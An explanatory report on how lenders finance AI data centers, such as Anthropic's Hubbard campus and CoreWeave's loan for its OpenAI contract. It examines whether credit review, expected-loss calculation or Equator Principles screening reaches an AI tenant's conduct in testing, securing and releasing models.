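# Screening data-center project loans on the conduct of their AI tenants

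## Who lends to an AI data center, and who is the tenant?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Many of the companies that make those models do not own the buildings. Developers borrow money to build them, AI companies or cloud firms rent them for years at a time, and the rent repays the loans. The lenders are banks and private credit, meaning investment funds and insurers that lend as banks do.

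Before making a loan, lenders study whether the tenant can pay and whether the site will have electricity. Many banks also review the harm a site may do to nearby people and nature. Lenders seldom ask how the tenant develops, tests and uses its AI. Whether they could ask, and whether a loan would let them influence those practices, depends first on what each party has promised the others.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports two figures from the share-sale filing of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first six months of 2026, and at the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Other companies carry that capacity on their balance sheets, and they can finance it because Anthropic has promised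 to pay.

### The basic contracts

A developer usually sets up a project company to own a single data center and borrow against it, rather than borrowing in its own name. The project company is usually also the landlord. Its loan is normally non-recourse, which means the lenders can be repaid only from the project's income and assets and have no claim on the owners' other wealth. If the project fails during construction, the lenders are left with a claim on an unfinished data center.

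Lenders care a great deal about where a data center's income will come from. Often one company, the anchor tenant, has a long lease that supplies most or all of the money that repays the loan. The lease gives the tenant space and power for a fixed term in return for rent, which the tenant typically owes whether or not it fills the space. Lenders who doubt that the tenant will last the term may want a guarantee, or backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to pay the rent if the tenant does not.

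The loan agreement also contains covenants, which are promises to do, report or avoid something while the loan is outstanding, such as keeping the building insured or taking on no further debt. A serious breach can be an event of default, which lets the lenders demand early repayment or take over the collateral. Covenants bind whoever signs them, which is usually the project company, while the tenant signs the lease.

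### The Hubbard campus

Nexus Data Centers, a developer, is building a 2,900-acre campus with its own gas-fired power plant in Hubbard, a small Texas city about 70 miles south of Dallas. Anthropic will be the main tenant. This is Nexus's first campus project.

Around September 2025, Eagle Point Credit Management, a private credit firm in Connecticut, began work on a loan of about $150 million, with the land as collateral. The two companies enlarged the plan several times over the following months. According to 金融界's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg, the deal became easier to arrange once Anthropic had won the tenancy through a bidding process and Google had agreed to back the senior debt (the part repaid first). By August 2026 the whole package came to roughly $16 billion, about a hundred times the loan first planned.

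Everything else in the chain depends on Anthropic's promises to pay. The company owes rent under four leases at the campus and separate payments under contracts to buy power from the on-site plant, which will generate up to 1.6 gigawatts.

Google backs both streams. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters and CNBC, reported that Google limited its support to the minimum the lenders required and expects a stake of about 20% in the data center and power project in return. The support takes effect only when the data center is complete (Colliander, 2026, *Bankernas AI-larm*), so investors carry the risk of delays and cost overruns until then. The planned completion date of the first building is October 29, 2027, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026).

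Accounts differ on what Google promised. Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, followed Bloomberg in writing that Google had guaranteed the safer debt itself. Reuters reported that Google had guaranteed Anthropic's rent and power commitments, under four leases and the power contracts. The Reuters version is probably right, since it is more specific and Colliander describes the guarantee the same way. The difference matters somewhat legally, because a guarantee of debt is a promise to the bank, while a guarantee of rent is ordinarily a promise to the landlord, who can then pledge it to the bank. Either way, Google's money would end up with the bank. Nobody has reported a promise from Anthropic to the bank.

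The bank group, led by Morgan Stanley, provides a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility, together about $15 billion. A bridge loan is short-term debt that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. A revolving credit facility lets the borrower borrow, repay and borrow again. The banks plan to refinance the debt in the bond market soon after Nexus draws it, so the banks that examine the tenant may not be the lenders that rely on its rent for repayment.

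Press reports describe the borrower only as Nexus, but the Texas register lists the landlord, the owner of the first building, as Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC, which looks like a project company. Whether that company also signed the bank loan is not public, though in a standard project financing it or a close affiliate would have.

Eagle Point's own loan, now about $1.3 billion, ranks below the bank debt. It is a "HoldCo" loan, which generally means a loan to a holding company above the project company, though w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus' hyperscale campus* (2026) identifies the borrower only as a subsidiary of Nexus. A HoldCo lender is paid only from the cash left after the project pays its senior lenders, so it charges more. According to the credit-news service Octus, one Nexus affiliate, Nexus Apex Holdings, already had a loan from Eagle Point at 11 percentage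 points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for dollar loans. The new money completed the first phase's financing and let Nexus make its final decision to build.

Anthropic intends to fill the campus with tensor processing units, the AI chips that Google developed with Broadcom, under separate financing.

Once the campus is running, payments should flow roughly in this order. Anthropic pays rent and power charges to the Nexus companies, which pay the bank group or the bondholders who have replaced it. Eagle Point collects from what is left, and the owners, probably including Google, take the rest. If Anthropic stops paying, Google covers the shortfall up to its limit.

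Google has more ties to Anthropic than anyone else in this chain, as guarantor, chip supplier and prospective part-owner of the site. A lender that wanted to learn how Anthropic behaves would do better to start with Google than with Nexus, because Google is better informed. But Google also makes competing AI models, so Anthropic would have good reason not to let Google inspect its conduct.

Morgan Stanley also appears, beside Goldman Sachs, on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned public share sale. Banks that sell a company's shares investigate it closely, so some people at Morgan Stanley probably know Anthropic well. But banks wall off such work from their lending, and knowing about a tenant's conduct doesn't give a lender the tenant's promise about it.

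An outsider has less information about the tenant. When Nexus registered the first building with the state in June 2026, the tenant entry read "Not Assigned."

### Chains in which the AI company is further away

At Hubbard, the AI company rents the building itself, but often it is a customer of another company that rents the building. That company may be a neocloud, a newer cloud company that rents out computing power mainly for AI. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, closed a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025 to serve a long-term contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

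CoreWeave (2025) announced the terms. Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG led the deal, Goldman Sachs helped arrange it, and seven more banks joined, including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, BBVA and Société Générale. The lenders pay out the money in stages, and CoreWeave must use it to buy and maintain equipment, hardware and cloud systems. The collateral is substantially all the assets of one subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII. The loan runs until August 2030 at 4 percentage points above SOFR, far below the 11 points on the loan to Nexus's affiliate. But a loan to a listed company for chips is too different from a loan to a new developer for us to infer much about tenants from that gap.

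One company or corporate group stands between OpenAI and these banks, as one does between Anthropic and the banks at Hubbard. But OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave is for computing services. The announcement mentions no lease to OpenAI, and OpenAI does not need one, since a cloud customer can use the machines without renting the premises. If CoreWeave rents the hall where the machines stand, then CoreWeave is the tenant on any loan against the hall, and OpenAI is the tenant's customer. The announcement includes warm remarks about CoreWeave and its lenders from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, but they are not binding.

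Anthropic's arrangements with Fluidstack, another neocloud, put an extra company between Anthropic and the lenders that finance the buildings. The research group Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind one build-out for Anthropic and found that the chips and the buildings were financed separately. About $35 billion went toward Google's chip systems, and Broadcom conditionally supports much of that debt in case Anthropic stops paying. For the buildings, five companies raised about $15.2 billion to construct 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity at sites where Fluidstack is the tenant. Google's conditional support for the buildings applies if Fluidstack stops paying, even though Anthropic will use both the chips and the buildings.

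Another such chain was under negotiation in the autumn of 2026. Nscale, a young cloud provider, wants to develop a 460-megawatt data center that Anthropic plans to use, and Nvidia, the chipmaker, was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of the debt, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. The parties had not yet signed an agreement. Dina (2026) reported in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* that Anthropic can withdraw if the funding misses a deadline.

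| Parties | Hubbard campus | Fluidstack sites | CoreWeave loan, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender and borrower | Loans to Nexus companies | Loans to five developers | Loan to CoreWeave |
| Borrower and its tenant or customer | Four leases and power contracts with Anthropic | Leases with Fluidstack | Service agreement with OpenAI |
| Neocloud and AI company | No neocloud involved | Fluidstack supplies Anthropic | CoreWeave, itself the borrower, supplies OpenAI |
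| Outside guarantor | Google, after completion | Google, if Fluidstack stops paying | None announced |
| Lender and AI company | No contract reported | No contract reported | No contract reported |

The bottom row is the difficulty. Suppose an anchor tenant pays its rent on time but releases a powerful model that it has barely tested. The project company has kept all its covenants, so the lenders have no complaint against their borrower. The tenant may have acted recklessly, but it never promised the lenders that it wouldn't. A contract generally gives rights only to the parties who made it, and the lenders made theirs with the project company.

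In large project loans, lenders often want a direct agreement with the most important tenant, a contract that gives lender and tenant rights against each other if the landlord defaults. One may well exist at Hubbard without having been reported, since the documents there are private. Such an agreement usually serves to keep the rent paid and the lease in force when the landlord gets into trouble, so a lender that wanted promises about AI would have to add them. The other way to bind the tenant is a flow-down clause, a loan term that requires the borrower to put a matching obligation into its lease. At the Fluidstack sites, the obligation would have to flow down twice, first into Fluidstack's lease and then into its contract with Anthropic.

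### What counts as tenant conduct

Tenant conduct here means how an AI company develops, tests, secures and releases its models, and what uses it permits. It includes whether the company checks a new model for dangerous abilities before release, how well it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and whether it will sell to a customer who wants the model for mass surveillance. Where a neocloud holds the lease, "tenant" must also include the AI company whose models run on the machines, because a lender that checked only the company named on the lease would examine Fluidstack and miss Anthropic.

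Whether a tenant can pay its rent is a separate question from whether it behaves responsibly. Misconduct can affect payment when it leads to lawsuits, bans or lost customers, and a lender worried about those already has a commercial reason to look at conduct. The harder case is conduct that hurts outsiders without affecting the rent. A guarantee makes that case more common, since after completion the Hubbard lenders can turn to Google even if Anthropic has ruined itself. Colliander relays an analyst's view that the banks are in effect pricing the debt against Google's balance sheet, with Anthropic's credit only as the trigger.

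The building's physical effects are also separate from the tenant's conduct. The gas plant at Hubbard will produce the same emissions per unit of power whether the chips next door run a well-tested model or a dangerous one. A lender can send an engineer to the site to measure noise, water use and emissions. But a visit to any single site would reveal very little about an AI company's conduct, because the company may train a model in one state, test it from an office in another and run it in a dozen data centers, each with its own lenders.

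Responsibility for security may be split between the landlord, who controls the fences and guards, and the tenant, who controls who can log in. A thief could steal the model weights by getting past either set of protections. A lender can already require fences and guards in its covenants with the project company, but it needs the tenant's cooperation to set requirements for logins.

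## Why do most lenders look only at credit and power?

Karen Fang, Bank of America's global head of infrastructure and sustainable finance, looks mainly at whether a data-center project is ready and whether its credit is good. By readiness she means permits, approvals and the support of nearby residents. She told Reuters this in August 2026, in a story Idaho Business Review published as *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026).

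A tenant with a reckless approach to AI could pass both the credit and power tests. Lenders have reasons for not screening for this that are sensible from their point of view, and most of them concern who would lose money if something went wrong.

### What lenders examine

Banks usually start talking to a developer at least a year before construction. They pay for technical, environmental, zoning, appraisal and insurance reviews, and they worry about spending that effort on a project that never goes ahead.

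Data-center owners usually pay for land, power and permits themselves, Mike Schwartz said in Analysys Mason's *CFO interview*. Schwartz is the finance chief of Pure DC, which develops data centers in Europe and the Middle East. Once a customer signs a long lease, he said, lenders will fund a large share of the cost. They are "ultimately financing the cashflows and the assurance of those cashflows."

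Lenders study the tenant closely as a source of rent. A borrower gets a much lower interest rate when its tenant is more likely to pay. According to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), a venture-capital firm's account of the market, CoreWeave can borrow at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR when its customer is a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies), but pays 4.5 to 5.5 points above SOFR when the customer is weaker, on broadly the same hardware.

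Lenders also want the lease to outlast the loan and to give the tenant few ways out. Oracle, the tenant of a New Mexico project with an $18 billion loan, alarmed them in the autumn of 2026. When the power supply ran late, it sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond its control excuse or postpone its obligations. People familiar with the loan said Oracle would owe its rent even if the power never came, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese article relaying The Information. One banker still expected some banks to ask for stronger protection. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters story and so a weak source, adds that loan investors are now studying termination rights in long leases.

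Checklists written for lenders follow the same lines. ProSight's *What Lenders Need To Underwrite in AI Data Centers*, from a banking-industry association, names five areas:

- power and water
- regulation and community pressure
- the cost of replacing outdated equipment
- the sources of revenue
- the operator's competence

The last area includes cybersecurity, the closest item on the list to tenant conduct, but it is there to assess whether the operator can run a complex building. The rating agency KBRA (2026) has a longer list, from power costs to how easily someone else could replace the operator, and it is also about whether the money will keep coming in.

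Some lenders also ask what the chips are for. Wells Fargo's *Banking the Advanced Computing Ecosystem* explains that the value of a cluster of AI chips depends on the work it does, so the bank weighs "workload stickiness" (how hard it would be for a customer to move the work elsewhere) alongside the length of the contract and how fast the hardware ages. A mass-surveillance service and a hospital's records system might score equally well on stickiness.

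The checks continue after signing. Kevin Curtin, head of AI infrastructure investment banking at JPMorgan, told Reuters that before each drawdown (each payment of loan money), builders must show that they still meet the covenants and monitoring requirements. The data-center company CyrusOne can spend part of its $9.7 billion credit facility on new construction, but only if all the permits and leases are in place. Lenders are willing to keep asking the same questions for years when they think the answers affect repayment.

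Bank supervisors seem to be asking about repayment too. In early November 2026, news outlets reported that the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was considering a review of their data-center loans. Inspectors might look at how banks project future cash flow, value collateral and set aside money for defaults, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026) and 东方财富网's *欧洲央行据称拟审查银行数据中心贷款 AI信贷风险持续发酵* (2026). The ECB had not settled the details, including how it would assess wider AI-related risks, so the review could conceivably still cover tenants' conduct.

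Supervisors had asked earlier about banks' dependence on technology companies. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that they wanted to know, for instance, what a bank would do if a cloud provider or data center became unavailable at short notice, which is a question about the bank's own computers.

### How local opposition got onto the list

Lenders can quickly change what they examine. Riley Thompson is a vice president at Mitsubishi HC Capital America, which finances equipment such as AI chips. In *Landlords, electricity, municipal pushback weigh on data center lending* (Donoghue, 2026), he lists what his company now wants to know before it lends: which data center the chips will go into, how well capitalized it is, who the other tenants are and what the electricity costs. He said the company considered none of this a year earlier. Some lenders had learned to check after financing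 chips for borrowers who turned out to have no data center to put them in.

Local opposition has also become a risk to projects. People near proposed sites complain about noise, water use and higher power bills, and for years developers treated these complaints as a public-relations problem. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a research firm that tracks the disputes, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. By August, 210 moratoriums were in force across 43 states, most imposed by counties, cities and townships, according to figures from the investment firm Interconnected Capital that Donoghue cites. New York has paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year. Voters seem to approve of such limits. EconoTimes reported that Ballotpedia found majorities for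 tighter limits in at least 46 of roughly 50 local ballot measures in 2026.

A blocked project hurts a lender because it produces no rent. Delay also hurts, since costs rise while the building earns nothing. EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks* notes that the danger is greatest during construction. Thompson also worries that local governments could shut down some finished sites.

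In *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley's analysts concluded in August 2026 that developers and their backers must treat political backlash as something to be "underwritten like land, power, or labor," that is, judged as a risk before they commit money. Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*, found that opposition had changed how the biggest banks manage risk but had not slowed their lending. A senior banker at a foreign lender told Reuters that investors were growing comfortable with pricing the risk of cancellation.

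Local opposition is the best precedent for adding tenant conduct to what lenders screen for, but it is a discouraging one. Lenders began considering local opposition after it had stopped projects worth billions of dollars, and they could track it through public hearings, permit records and published counts. There is no comparable public record of AI misconduct ruining loans.

An AI tenant's conduct might matter to a lender when the project needs zoning approval. Morgan Stanley separates complaints that a better design can resolve, such as water use, from "societal objections" that it can't. If some of those objections are to AI itself, a tenant known for carelessness could make a permit harder to get. But the bank names affordability, the environment and quality of life as the main causes of opposition, and how carefully a company handles AI wouldn't change how much water its data center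 uses.

### What misconduct costs a lender

Banks put a number on the risk of a loan with a simple formula:

**expected loss = chance of default × share lost × amount owed**

The share lost is the fraction of the debt that lenders fail to recover after selling or re-letting whatever the borrower pledged. Suppose a $1 billion loan funds a data center with one tenant. Over the life of the loan, there is a 4% chance that the tenant stops paying and the borrower defaults, in which case lenders would lose 40% of what they are owed. The expected loss is 0.04 × 0.40 × $1 billion, or $16 million.

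Now suppose the tenant tests its models carelessly, which adds one percentage point to the chance of default and changes nothing else.

| Hypothetical $1 billion loan | Chance of default | Share lost | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful tenant, no guarantee | 4% | 40% | $16 million |
| Careless tenant, no guarantee | 5% | 40% | $20 million |
| Either tenant, with a top-rated guarantor | 0.05% | 40% | $0.2 million |

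Carelessness costs the lender $4 million, or about 0.08 percentage points of interest a year over a five-year loan. In Wing's figures, the gap between CoreWeave's strong and weak customers is 2.25 to 3.25 points. The comparison is rough because interest rates cover more than expected loss, but it helps explain why a loan officer with limited time would study the tenant's accounts first.

Still, if one tenant in ten were careless in this way, and an inquiry always detected it, the inquiry would be worth up to a tenth of the $4 million, or $400,000, on average to a lender that could then charge more or decline the loan. That would pay for a decent review, so the formula doesn't justify ignoring conduct on every loan. The bigger problem is that the one percentage point is invented. Lenders estimate the effect of weak finances from long records of companies that failed, but they have no such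 record for AI companies that skipped a safety test.

The guarantee lowers the lender's risk far more. With a full guarantee, the lender loses money only if the tenant and the guarantor both fail, so the chance of loss can't be higher than the guarantor's chance of failing. The table uses that ceiling, which is 0.05% here. The tenant's conduct no longer affects the calculation, so a lender could finance the most reckless company in the industry at almost no extra risk to itself.

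Lenders still bear a little of the risk, because guarantees have limits and conditions. At Hubbard, a scandal that halted construction could hurt the lenders before Google's support began.

Lenders have also become less trusting of guarantees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave once told The Information that capital markets "will always have money" for building to serve customers with strong credit. But Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after a fall in technology shares, some banks were telling others in the market that they would be reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies. It attributes their caution to the selloff, changing views of AI's growth and worry about tighter oversight of data centers after the midterm elections. A bank that wants fewer AI loans can be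 choosier about tenants, but so far banks seem to be choosing on financial grounds.

### Harm to outsiders, short loans and hidden work

The formula includes only the lender's losses. Suppose the careless tenant in the example is a danger because its model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $10 billion and bankrupts the company. The expected harm to those people is $100 million, but the lender's expected loss rises by only $4 million, or by nothing if it has a full guarantee. Even a lender that calculated its expected loss perfectly would put far too little effort into preventing the accident, because nearly all the damage would fall on people who are not party to the loan.

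Many lenders also don't expect to hold the loan for long. The Hubbard banks plan to replace their bridge loan with bonds, and Schwartz says that owners have more ways to refinance once a building is running and earning steady income. Some borrowers use securitization, which means packaging debts together and selling slices with different levels of risk to investors such as insurers and pension funds, as Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) describes. If a bank expects to be repaid in two years and a tenant's conduct would take six to cause a disaster, the bank can leave the problem to whoever holds the debt by then.

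If buyers of the debt worried about the tenant's conduct, they would pay less for the debt, and the bank would have a reason to check before lending. But the buyers would need to know something about the tenant, and a pension fund with a slice of a large pool of debt is further from the tenant than the bank was.

Buyers do demand discounts for risks they can see. 董 reports that all four high-yield data-center bond sales since July 2026 involved some form of discount, compared with three of the ten before them. In one, the bitcoin miner CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar for a data center that Meta will use. Meta's credit is strong, and investors seem to have worried about construction. If discounts like these leave banks holding loans they had meant to sell, they will have more reason to think about year six.

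Even a curious lender would struggle to see what the machines are doing. Holovach (2026) argues in *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets* that lenders cannot see the actual output of the chips they pay for, and proposes reporting standards modeled on the energy industry's. The comparison suits a lender interested in income, since a meter shows how much electricity a power plant has sold.

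Meters would help a lender much less in judging conduct. A cluster training a model to find software flaws could run for the same hours and draw the same power as one answering customers' tax questions. To tell them apart, the lender would need information from the tenant, and the usual loan gives it no right to ask for it.

### When misconduct is a credit risk

But a tenant's misconduct can also threaten its ability to pay rent. Victims and governments can sue, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The company could lose a license it needs, or a government could order it to stop running its best model.

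A tenant's misconduct can cause the lender to lose money on some loans, but only if it costs the tenant so much that the tenant stops paying rent. Any guarantor also has to fail or find a way out of its promise, and the landlord has to be unable to find a new tenant at a similar rent. All of this has to happen before the loan is repaid.

The risk that a tenant will stop paying depends heavily on who the tenant is. Microsoft or Google could lose a very large lawsuit and still pay rent. The AI companies are more fragile. Anthropic reportedly made a net loss of $42 billion last year and has committed more than $500 billion to computing and infrastructure, according to 董. A net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash, but a company with commitments that large probably depends on investors as well as customers. A scandal that frightened investors could put the rent at risk even before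 customers left.

A government order to stop one model might do a lender little harm. The tenant could run an older model on the same chips, or rent the capacity to someone else if its lease allowed. It would probably still owe the rent. If Oracle must pay for a building that has no power, a tenant with a similar lease could hardly use an order against its own product as a reason not to pay. An order that closed the company's main business for a year would be much more dangerous to the lender, because the tenant might not have the money to pay the rent it owed.

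The landlord could then look for a replacement and, while computing power is scarce, would probably find one, which keeps the share of the debt lost low. The worst case for lenders is an accident so alarming that governments restrict the whole industry, because replacement tenants would be in trouble too. In the hypothetical loan, if the extra one-point chance of default came entirely from such an accident, and lenders then lost 80% of the debt, misconduct would add $8 million to the expected loss instead of $4 million. A bank with thirty data-center loans might take all the losses in the same month. Checking each tenant's accounts would give little warning of that, and neither would a rule that covered only the bank's own tenants, because the company that caused the accident might rent from a landlord the bank hasn't lent to.

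Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, has argued that the leading AI companies' potential liability is so large that they should ask the government to nationalize them. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, a personal newsletter, takes this to mean that no public market could bear the liability. He extends the argument to the debt behind the data centers, which he thinks Washington will end up holding. This is hard to test because nobody has a good estimate of the liability. But even if Karp is right, lenders won't necessarily become more careful, because a lender that expects a government rescue has less reason to investigate its tenants.

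Conduct affects credit risk most when the law already forbids it. Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip-export rules to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a data-center operator owned by the investment firm Bain, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). These rules restrict who may obtain advanced AI chips, and a borrower that breaks them risks penalties and the loss of business that repays the loan. A bank can therefore take an interest in them without any view about AI safety. It has much less financial reason to act on careless testing that breaks no law.

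Lenders to the same project can also have different reasons to care about a tenant's conduct. At Hubbard, the private credit firm Eagle Point ranks behind the banks, so it would take losses before they did if Anthropic got into serious trouble and Google's money didn't cover everything. On purely financial grounds, Eagle Point has more reason than the banks to ask how Anthropic behaves.

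## Does environmental and social screening already reach the tenant?

Some banks already review harms that may never cost them money. Before financing a dam or a mine, for example, they ask who will lose land and what will happen to the river. Many do so under the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework that ten financial institutions launched in 2003. If lenders already ordinarily examine any part of an AI tenant's conduct, they most likely do it in this review.

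### How the principles work on a loan

A member bank first checks whether the loan is in scope. The current rules, Equator Principles (2020), apply to project finance for any project that costs at least $10 million, a threshold that practically every AI data center meets. They also apply to a corporate loan when most of the money is for one project that the borrower controls, the loan lasts at least two years, and the whole loan and the bank's own share are each at least $50 million. The only other products in scope are project-finance advice, some bridge loans and some refinancings.

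The bank then puts the project in one of three categories based on how much harm it might do. In May 2026, Equator Principles (2026) released guidance by the engineering firm Arup on applying the rules to data centers, with an example for each category.

| Category | Possible harm | Arup's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Significant, and diverse, irreversible or unprecedented | 1-gigawatt campus on undeveloped land in a dry region |
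| B | Limited, mostly on or near the site, largely reversible | 80-megawatt shared data center on a former warehouse site |
| C | Little or none | 5-megawatt refit inside an existing building |

The borrower carries out the assessment itself or pays consultants to do it. For a Category A project, it must produce a full environmental and social impact assessment that covers any effects on human rights and the climate. The borrower proposes ways to prevent or reduce the harm and to compensate people for what remains. It must consult the communities affected, give them a way to complain, and put a summary of the assessment online. An independent consultant with no direct ties to the borrower reviews all this for the bank. The borrower then promises in the loan agreement to carry out its plans, and outside experts monitor it until the loan ends.

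The standard a project must meet depends on the country. In most developing countries, it is the Performance Standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's lender to private companies. In "Designated Countries," which have strong laws and institutions, it is national law. The Equator Principles website lists the United States as one of these, so for a campus in Texas the bank mainly confirms that the borrower obeys American environmental and social law. The bank must also consider whether an IFC standard would help with a particular risk. According to Global ELR's *Equator Principles Association Issues Guidance Note* (2022), such risks can include effects beyond the site, resettlement, and supply-chain problems.

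A bank may also add its own standards and requirements at its sole discretion. This provision gives a lender interested in AI the most room to act. A member could write a standard on model testing now and apply it alongside the water study without other members' agreement.

### Loans that may escape review

Some of the biggest AI loans may fall outside the principles. The Hubbard banks agreed to a bridge loan that they plan to replace with bonds. The principles apply to a bridge loan of less than two years only if the borrower intends to replace it with project finance or a project-related corporate loan, and bonds are not on the list of covered products. A careful bank might decide that these bonds would be equivalent to project finance. Even then, its main duties at the bridge stage would be to explain the principles to Nexus and ask it to confirm that it will follow them when it raises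 long-term money.

Loans for chips probably fall even further outside the rules. The 2020 Equator rules exclude asset finance, defined as loans to buy equipment that serves as the collateral. This describes CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan fairly well, although its lenders are also counting on income from the contract with OpenAI. In the Fluidstack build-out that Epoch AI traced, about $35 billion went toward chips and $15.2 billion toward buildings. If the chip debt counts as asset finance, roughly 70% of the borrowing needs no Equator review, even though it pays for the machines that will do the AI work.

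### The tenant as a user of power and water

Arup discusses tenants at length. Its diagram of a typical deal shows the familiar gap, with no contract between lenders and tenants. Arup also describes an "operational control" challenge, in which the borrower may not control the computers even though they are the point of the business and a major source of harm. Its example of such harm is their energy use.

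Arup therefore suggests that banks ask whether the lease contains environmental and social obligations, whether there are penalties for missing targets, whether anyone can audit the tenant, and whether the borrower has any influence over the tenant. Arup also says the borrower should try to bring other parties' practices into line with international standards as far as it can. Most of Arup's questions would be good ones to ask about tenant conduct if "AI safety" replaced "environmental and social."

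But Arup designed them for physical effects. It covers energy, greenhouse gases, water, waste, and the burden on nearby communities at length. It mentions AI as a type of workload that needs specialized chips, a lot of power and sometimes a lot of cooling water. It does not discuss model safety at all, including testing a model before release, protecting its weights from theft, or deciding who may use it.

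The Category A example shows how far such a review would go. In it, a borrower is building ten data-center buildings in a semi-arid region and will lease them to a technology company, which will run them. Gas plants will supply power for the first few years, until a renewable-energy farm is ready. Construction has begun, but nobody has consulted the small communities nearby. National law doesn't require a full impact assessment.

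The banks and their consultant identify the loss of land and habitat, heavy demand for water, possible local opposition, and the borrower's "limited control over operations." They call for a full impact assessment and a water strategy, and they check whether the lease gives the borrower audit rights and regular reports from the tenant. The example closely resembles Hubbard, where a bank could follow it exactly and learn how much water Anthropic would use without asking what Anthropic would train.

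Even the tenant's physical effects can fall outside what the review must cover. Companies count their greenhouse-gas emissions in three groups: Scope 1 from their own equipment, Scope 2 from the energy they buy, and Scope 3 from other companies in their value chain. Arup estimates that electricity can account for up to 80% of a data center's lifetime emissions, before any renewable power or offsets. If the tenant controls the electricity use, Arup treats those emissions as the landlord's Scope 3, which the principles don't require the landlord to count.

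A stricter bank could disagree, because the 2020 rules define Scope 2 by the energy "used by the Project," regardless of who pays for it. But if members can dispute whether a landlord must count its tenant's electricity, they're unlikely to find a duty to examine the tenant's models in the same rules.

Arup notes that very large tenants, usually big technology companies, themselves impose strict environmental and social requirements on the developers who build for them, with reporting duties and audit rights. Developers are therefore used to detailed obligations in a lease, but mostly as the party that has to meet them. A first-time campus developer like Nexus would be in a weak position to demand the same from Anthropic.

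Timing is also a problem. Arup observes that a bank has the most influence while the developer is still choosing the site and design, and very little once the data center is running, when the bank can mostly just monitor and suggest small improvements. This timing suits cooling systems, which change little after construction. But an AI company may release several new models during one lease, so the models that matter most may not exist when the bank has the most influence.

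### Privacy and the data center's purpose

Arup comes closest to addressing tenant conduct in section 3.8.5, two paragraphs on the use of data. It warns of risks to privacy and freedom of expression where the law lets authorities intercept communications, restrict content, shut down networks or demand data stored in the country. It advises banks to consider the borrower's clients and their intended uses, in proportion to the risk.

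This gives environmental and social staff grounds to ask who the tenant is and what it plans to do, questions they might otherwise assume the credit team had dealt with. A bank could cite it when asking a landlord whether a tenant intends to run surveillance systems for a police force, and could ask more if the answer is vague.

However, most of the dangers Arup lists come from governments using local law. Arup mentions the tenant's purposes but not how carefully the tenant builds or tests its AI. A company that sold mass surveillance might prompt a question, but one that had skipped testing whether its AI could help someone make biological weapons probably wouldn't.

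The section also gives little practical guidance. Arup supplies lists of questions on governance, energy, emissions, water and waste, but none on data use. Data use is also missing from its list of features typical of a Category A project, so concern about a tenant's use of data would not by itself move a project toward the strictest review. Member banks also have supplementary technical information that is not public, according to the June 2026 announcement (Equator Principles, 2026), but given the subject of the guidance, this information is more likely to cover cooling than model testing.

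Arup also points out that data-center operators typically don't control what others do with digital services. This is true of most landlords, so asking only the landlord would achieve little. Arup leaves each bank to judge data privacy, data use and the center's purpose case by case, under the bank's own lists of excluded and sensitive industries.

### Stretching the existing definitions

A determined lender might try to bring AI work under definitions that members already use. The Equator rules borrow many of theirs from the Performance Standards of the IFC (2012), and the most tempting is "associated facilities," meaning things outside the loan that the project depends on. IFC's test has three parts:

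- The loan does not pay for the facility.
- Nobody would have built or expanded it without the project.
- The project would not be viable without it.

A new power line to a remote data center easily passes the test. Anthropic's work on its models passes the first part and arguably the third, since that work is why Anthropic pays rent. It fails the second, because a company with $321 billion of future leases would develop its models somewhere else if Hubbard did not exist. The work also isn't a facility in any ordinary sense, as IFC's examples are roads, railways, pipelines, warehouses and power plants.

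The chips at Hubbard are a better candidate, since other lenders will finance them and the data center can't earn revenue without them. But the bank would learn little about the tenant's conduct by classifying them this way. IFC defines impacts as changes to the physical, natural or cultural environment, and effects on workers and the surrounding community. The bank would therefore learn about the chips' electricity use and disposal. If a criminal in another country used a model running on the chips to defraud pensioners, the harm would fall outside IFC's definition because the pensioners are not part of the surrounding community.

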